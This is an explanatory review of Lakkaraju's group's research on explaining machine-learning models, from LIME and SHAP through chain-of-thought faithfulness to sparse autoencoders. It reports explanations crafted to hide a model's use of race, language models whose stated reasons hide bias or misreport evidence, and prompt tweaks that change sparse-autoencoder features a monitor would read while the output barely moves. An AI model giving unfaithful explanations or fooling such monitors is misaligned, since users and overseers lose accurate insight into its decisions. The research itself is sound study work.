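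Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They also wrote three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules that almost always gave the same answer as the model. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and asked them whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

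| What the student saw | Race and gender appear | Jail and court record appear | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation A | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation B | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation C | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender accounted for most of the effect. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but it evidently didn't deter them.

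The effect is too big to be due to chance, but the 9.8 ratio is imprecise. With 41 people in four groups, 9.1% must be one student out of 11, and 88% is probably eight out of nine. If one more student had trusted the model after reading its real rules, the ratio would have been 4.9.

Explanation C could match the model so closely because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani illustrate this with two features that always have equal values. A model that uses only one and an explanation that uses only the other will agree on every case. The tutorial slides use "faithfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably, but this example is a good reason to distinguish them, because an explanation can reproduce every output of a model and still be wrong about how the model produces those outputs.

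The study is limited because its participants were students rather than judges, and the researchers designed the explanations to mislead. It shows what a dishonest vendor could do, not how often ordinary tools mislead people by accident. Lakkaraju and Bastani also tried a remedy with the six remaining students, who could ask for different views of the model, such as how it treated each race. Only one of them trusted the model, which is promising, but six people is a very small sample.

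### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already argued against relying on black box models that come with explanations, because the explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model exactly, a bank could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody knows which applicants those are.

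Rudin's main example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's journalists fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica's explanation wrongly attributed a use of race to COMPAS, whereas Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation in the bail study hid a model's actual use of race.

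Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate, which is the usual defence of them, at least for data whose features mean something to people. A model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data.

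Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed the objection near the start of the tutorial. They told the audience to build an interpretable model whenever it would be accurate enough for the job. When it wouldn't be, they said, "post hoc explanations come to the rescue!" They thought some tasks do involve a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and that some people don't have the data to build their own model.

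The two sides barely disagree about loan scores. Loan data are the kind Rudin has in mind, so by the tutorial's own rule the bank should usually build a readable model. A regulator is in a harder position because it has no say over which model the bank uses. Post hoc explanations can help the regulator, but they are better at raising suspicion than at removing it. An explanation that points to race is a reason to look more closely, but the bail study shows that the absence of such a sign proves little. The tutorial's phrase "come to the rescue" was too optimistic, given that more than 50 of its later slides covered what goes wrong.

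Rudin still opposes black boxes for high-stakes decisions. In an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she said that she and her collaborators had proved that simple models do as well as complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy. She accepts black boxes where mistakes don't matter much, or where a person can correct the output, as with the outline of an organ on a medical scan. She also said that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, or even what that would mean.

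### From explanation methods to generative AI

The NeurIPS tutorial closed with advice for anyone introducing a new explanation method. They should say who it is for and what it will let those people do, and be open about its weaknesses. They should also test it on real users if possible, and support their claims with measurements rather than anecdotes. Many saliency methods would have had difficulty meeting this standard because, as Adebayo and colleagues pointed out, their designers had often judged them by how good the pictures looked.

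In 2021 the tutorials focused mainly on the limits of explanation methods. In *Explainable ML*, presented at the machine learning and health conference CHIL, Lakkaraju described LIME and SHAP as "brittle, unstable" and open to attack. She also presented two possible fixes. One trains explanations to hold up when the data shift, and the other reports how uncertain an explanation is, so that users can specify the level of confidence they want. That year she also taught a session at FAccT with Shalmali Joshi and Chirag Agarwal, which Class Central lists as *Explainable ML in the Wild: When Not to Trust Your Explanations*.

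The abstract for the NeurIPS tutorial had been more upbeat, calling explanation techniques "an attractive solution". But Lakkaraju was already sceptical before 2021. TWIML AI's June 2020 podcast *AI for High-Stakes Decision-Making with Hima Lakkaraju* discusses a keynote she had just given on the "perils" of black-box explanations. The change in tone may have had more to do with the audience, since people in health and policy are more likely to act on an explanation than to invent a new way of producing one.

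By 2022 she was also teaching people how to monitor models already in use. In a talk from that year's FAccT, posted as Fiddler AI's *FAccT 2022*, she covered using explanations to do this. A bank, for example, might use them to notice that its model has begun to rely heavily on a feature that used to matter little.

In 2023 Lakkaraju turned to generative AI and taught tutorials on it at FAccT, ICML and KDD, a data mining conference. Her co-presenters were Nazneen Rajani and Krishnaram Kenthapadi, who worked at Fiddler AI, a model-monitoring company that Lakkaraju had advised. Much of the 2020 material is hard to apply to generative AI. The presenters had warned then that language tasks often don't produce a single label to explain, and the most recent language model in their examples was GPT-3. LIME and SHAP explain one score at a time, but each word in a chatbot's answer has its own score,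 and explaining every word separately would take far more text than the answer.

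## The research of students and postdocs, 2020 to 2026

Lakkaraju's students and postdocs worked mostly on testing and repairing explanation methods until they turned to language models, at about the same time as her tutorials did. Dylan Slack was a PhD student at UC Irvine who worked with both Lakkaraju and Sameer Singh. Satyapriya Krishna was a PhD student at Harvard, and Chirag Agarwal was a postdoc there. According to Lakkaraju's CV, by late 2025 Slack was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Krishna was a research scientist at Amazon, and Agarwal was an assistant professor at the University of Virginia.

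### Error bars for LIME and SHAP

Slack, Sophie Hilgard, Emily Jia, Singh and Lakkaraju showed in 2020 that LIME and SHAP can miss bias in a model built to hide it. Slack's next project dealt with a more ordinary problem, which is that both tools' explanations can change from run to run without warning because they rely on random variants of the input. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from data on criminal defendants, where LIME's explanation from 100 variants contradicted its explanation from 2,000.

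Their Bayesian versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat each score from the black box as a linear explanation plus an error:

$$f(z)=\phi^{\top}z+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions, $z$ is a variant, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight that LIME or SHAP gives it. Dividing by the weight allows larger errors on distant variants. Bayes' rule then gives a range of probable values for each attribution. The range is centred on the number the ordinary tool would have produced, so the user gets the usual explanation with error bars. In the example, the ranges overlapped at 100 variants, so the user could see that the ranking wasn't settled. At 2,000 variants, they had narrowed enough to show that the defendant's sex mattered most.

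The same model estimates how many more queries an explanation needs:

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/q)^2}-S$$

$S$ is the number of queries so far, $s^2$ is the explanation's weighted squared error on them, and $\bar\pi$ is their average weight. $W$ sets how narrow the range must be, and $q$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Halving $W$ quadruples the total number of queries. For images of a handwritten 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000, so any fixed default would use too many queries for some images and far too few for others.

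Slack and colleagues computed 95% ranges for attributions from 100 variants and checked them against the attributions from 10,000. The ranges contained the 10,000-variant value 91–97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88–98% for BayesSHAP. They are well calibrated to the values LIME or SHAP would produce with more sampling, but those values may still be wrong about the model. A separate error term measures how badly a linear explanation fits, and more sampling doesn't remove that error.

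The new explanations were also 53% more stable on average, by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure. The error bars don't alter the attributions, so the gain presumably came from another change, querying the black box where the explanation was least certain instead of at random. In a study with 31 people, the researchers covered the parts of handwritten digits that each tool ranked highest. People misread 30.7% of the digits when BayesLIME's choices were covered and 25.7% when LIME's were, a small sign that BayesLIME had found more informative parts. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are probably still vulnerable to the attack from Slack's earlier paper if they sample the same way as the originals.

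### TalkToModel

A doctor or loan officer may not know which explanation to ask for in the first place. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, let people ask in ordinary English. Lakkaraju and Singh shared the senior role on the project. The system works in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a command in a small purpose-built language, which has operations such as selecting a group of patients, changing a feature or listing the model's mistakes.
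2. The system runs the command on the data and the black box. If the command calls for attributions, it computes several versions of LIME and SHAP, adds noise to the features each one ranks highest, and keeps the explanation whose top features move the prediction most.
3. It puts the result into a prewritten sentence.

For example, a user can ask what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and how those predictions would change if the patients' body mass index rose by 10. The share predicted to have diabetes would rise from 53.2% to 69.9%.

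The language model only translates questions into commands, so it can't invent an explanation, though it can mistranslate a question. The best version produced exactly the right command for 64–77% of test questions, depending on the dataset, but for only 24–51% of questions that combined operations in ways absent from its training data.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. They recruited 45 health workers and 13 machine learning professionals, who each answered five questions about a diabetes model with one tool and five with the other.

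| Measure | Health workers | ML professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Found TalkToModel easier | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| Felt more confident with it | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| Would be more likely to use it in future | 73.3% | 53.8% |
| Questions completed with the dashboard | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Questions completed with TalkToModel | 86.2% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy on completed questions, dashboard | 66.1% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy on completed questions, TalkToModel | 91.8% | 100% |

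The median time per question fell from 159 seconds to 76. The professionals got every completed answer right with TalkToModel, but only seven of the 13 said they would be more likely to use it in future. One preferred to draw conclusions from the data without help.

Most of the questions were look-ups, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Two questions that take several clicks to answer in the dashboard accounted for nearly half of the errors people made with it. So the study is good evidence that asking questions is quicker and easier than searching through menus, but it didn't test whether people became better at judging when to trust the diabetes model.

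### The disagreement problem

TalkToModel needed a way to select between explanations because different methods often explain the same prediction differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), joint first authors Krishna and Tessa Han and their colleagues studied how often this happens and what people do about it.

They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods conflict. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

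Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement is stricter and counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Suppose $k=3$ and LIME's top features for a loan applicant are income, debt and age, in that order, while SHAP's are income, age and postcode. Both lists include income and age, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only income is in the same position, so rank agreement is 1/3. Another measure, sign agreement, would also drop to 1/3 if the two methods agreed on the direction of income's effect but not of age's.

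The researchers applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to data on defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to large image networks. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when they ranked patches of the image. But the pixel rankings from two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

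Feature agreement needs careful interpretation when a dataset has few features. The defendant data have only seven, and the main comparison used the top five, so any two lists share at least three features. Random lists would average 0.71 agreement. Rank agreement is more informative in that case.

In a separate online study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, including its theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned the explanation's match with their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky, because the misleading explanations in Lakkaraju's bail study persuaded people by showing them the features they expected.

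Of the 14 participants who said they had met the problem at work, 12 (86%) either used personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve disagreements. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more. This would spare practitioners from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

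### OpenXAI

If practitioners are to choose an explanation by measurement, they need agreed tests. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, put 11 of them into one open-source package, along with six explanation methods, seven real datasets and ready-trained models. Dan Ley is a Harvard PhD student of Lakkaraju's. The tests cover three qualities:

- **Faithfulness:** Where the right explanation is known, OpenXAI uses Krishna and Han's agreement measures to compare a method's answer with it. Elsewhere, it perturbs the top features, much like the deletion test in the tutorials.
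- **Stability:** It adapts Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio, comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the input, the model's internal activity or its output.
- **Fairness:** It compares the scores between groups, such as men and women.

The right explanation of a model is hard to know even when the data is artificial. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model could learn to use C and D instead, and a correct explanation of that model would look wrong. OpenXAI's artificial datasets avoid this problem by making all the features independent.

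For logistic regression, the correct explanation is the model's coefficients. On a home-equity credit dataset, the plain gradient had a feature agreement of 1.00 with these coefficients, LIME had 0.91, and SHAP had 0.195, barely above the 0.149 for random explanations. SHAP also did poorly when Agarwal and colleagues perturbed the top features.

These scores don't prove that SHAP is wrong. If debt has a large coefficient but an applicant's debt is average, the gradient for debt is large because it measures the slope, while the SHAP value is close to zero because it measures debt's contribution to this applicant's score. Tests that compare explanations with coefficients, or add similar amounts of noise to each feature, favour methods that measure slopes. The same difference probably explains some of the disagreement that Krishna and Han found, so users have to decide whether they want slopes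 or contributions before a benchmark can help.

OpenXAI was still useful for exposing trade-offs. LIME scored well on faithfulness but was about as unstable as random explanations. Integrated gradients was the most stable method. On census income data, the faithfulness of SHAP's explanations differed noticeably between men and women.

### Preference training and trustworthiness

Krishna later worked on language models with Aaron Li, a Harvard master's student. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) asked whether training on human preferences makes these models more trustworthy. Their paper, *More RLHF, More Trust?*, was presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They first trained four models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, to imitate the answers people had preferred in about 100,000 comparisons. They then used two standard algorithms to train each model to favour preferred answers over rejected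 ones.

| Property | Test | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Complete sentences likely to draw out abuse | Negligible |
| Stereotypical bias | Say whether it agrees with 1,152 prejudiced statements | 150% more bias |
| Machine ethics | Say whether each of 983 wrong acts is against morality | 31% better |
| Truthfulness | Answer 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% less accurate |
| Privacy | Keep personal details secret after being told to | 12% more leakage |

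The ethics and bias results may both reflect a greater tendency to agree. "Yes" was always right in the ethics test and always wrong in the bias test, so a model that had simply learned to agree more would do better on ethics and worse on bias. Li and colleagues suggest that this tendency explains the rise in bias, but they treat the gain in ethics as real.

Bias and truthfulness worsened mostly while the models were learning to imitate preferred answers, before they had learned from any comparisons. Privacy leakage rose mainly in the second stage. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and the training data were general-purpose. The researchers expected similar trends in larger models but didn't test any, and they noted that leading developers were already adding safety labels and explicit rules. The results are better evidence of the risks of generic preference data than of how current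 models behave.

### Plausible and faithful explanations from language models

Preference training may also affect how models explain themselves. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), Agarwal, Sree Harsha Tanneru (another Harvard master's student) and Lakkaraju expanded on the worry from Lakkaraju's AI2050 interview and warned that making explanations more plausible might make them less faithful. In their example, a model was asked whether a sentence about a footballer taking a throw-in was plausible, and it chose option B. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant the opposite, and gave a new reason about which players take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options.

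The paper is mainly an argument. A few months later, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) ran experiments that tried to make models' step-by-step reasoning more faithful, reported in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They measured faithfulness with a test from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researcher gives the model its own reasoning one step at a time and checks how likely it is to reach its final answer. If the model is already very likely to answer that 5! is 120 before it has read the multiplication, the written steps probably didn't produce the answer. If that likelihood rises only gradually, the reasoning gets a higher score.

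Ley and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 3 model, though not every remedy on every model:

- Showing the model examples of faithful reasoning raised its score in most cases, but often made its answers less accurate.
- Fine-tuning on such examples worked in some places only. On a logic test, GPT-3.5's faithfulness rose from 0.40 to 0.51 while its accuracy slipped from 0.47 to 0.43. On algebra problems, the same method did nothing useful.
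- Editing the model's internal activity, by pushing selected attention heads in a direction associated with faithful reasoning, brought almost no gain.

GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three models but did poorly on faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues had also found that larger models were less faithful on most tasks. This is partly because the test gives a low score to any model that can answer without working through the steps. But a mathematician who knows that 5! is 120 can still write out an honest derivation. A low score shows that the model didn't need the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning misdescribes what the model did.

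*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) uses a more direct test. A second language model changes one concept in a question at a time, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptom, to find out which concepts affect the tested model's answer. These are then compared with the concepts that the tested model's explanation implies were important. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and others misreported which medical evidence had influenced the answer. These results support Lakkaraju's worry about medical explanations much better than the throw-in example does.

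The idea that plausibility comes at the expense of faithfulness has less support. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that the two rose together across models, although the sample was small and another language model rated plausibility. *LExT* (2025) reports a similar pattern on medical questions, with Llama and Gemma doing well on both and Phi 3.5 and Meditron doing badly on both. Better models may be better at both, but a doctor reading a single convincing explanation still can't tell whether it is true.

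Measurement remains the main obstacle. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for judging individual chains of reasoning, as Ley and Tanneru had tried to do. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, points out that researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly. They rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the verdict can change with the task and the model. The thesis calls validating faithfulness an open problem. In effect, the tests of explanations now have the disagreement problem that the explanations had.

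### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can look inside a language model instead of relying on its unreliable explanations of itself. A sparse autoencoder turns the model's internal activity into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given word, and learns to rebuild the activity from that list. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. A label like "medical advice" is easy to read, but, like a LIME score, it leaves open whether the model uses the feature and whether the explanation would stay the same after a small change to the input.

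Usha Bhalla, a Harvard PhD student, took up the first question in a 2024 preprint with Suraj Srinivas, Asma Ghandeharioun and Lakkaraju. They changed a feature and checked whether the model's output changed as the feature's label would suggest, much as OpenXAI perturbs the features an explanation ranks highest. The interventions worked inconsistently and often made the text less coherent. Simply prompting the model tended to work better.

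Li took up the second question with Srinivas, Bhalla and Lakkaraju. In most of the settings they tried, they found tiny changes to a prompt that altered the autoencoder's features while leaving the language model's output almost the same. Researchers had earlier found the same fragility in saliency maps. It matters for anyone who hopes to use such features to monitor a model, because someone could change what the monitor reports while barely changing the model's output.

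Bhalla worked on temporal sparse autoencoders with Alex Oesterling, Claudio Mayrink Verdun, Lakkaraju and Flavio Calmon. Because the topic of a passage rarely changes from one word to the next, the training encourages some features to stay similar across neighbouring words. This helps separate meaning from grammar and other details that change with each word. Steadier features are easier to interpret, but they don't necessarily reflect what the model computes more accurately.

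Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) question a more basic assumption in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a collaboration that extends well beyond Lakkaraju's group. A standard sparse autoencoder represents each concept as a single direction in the model's internal space, but some concepts may form a curve or surface, as the days of the week might form a circle. An autoencoder could split such a circle into several features, each with a sensible label, and the person reading them would miss that they belong together.
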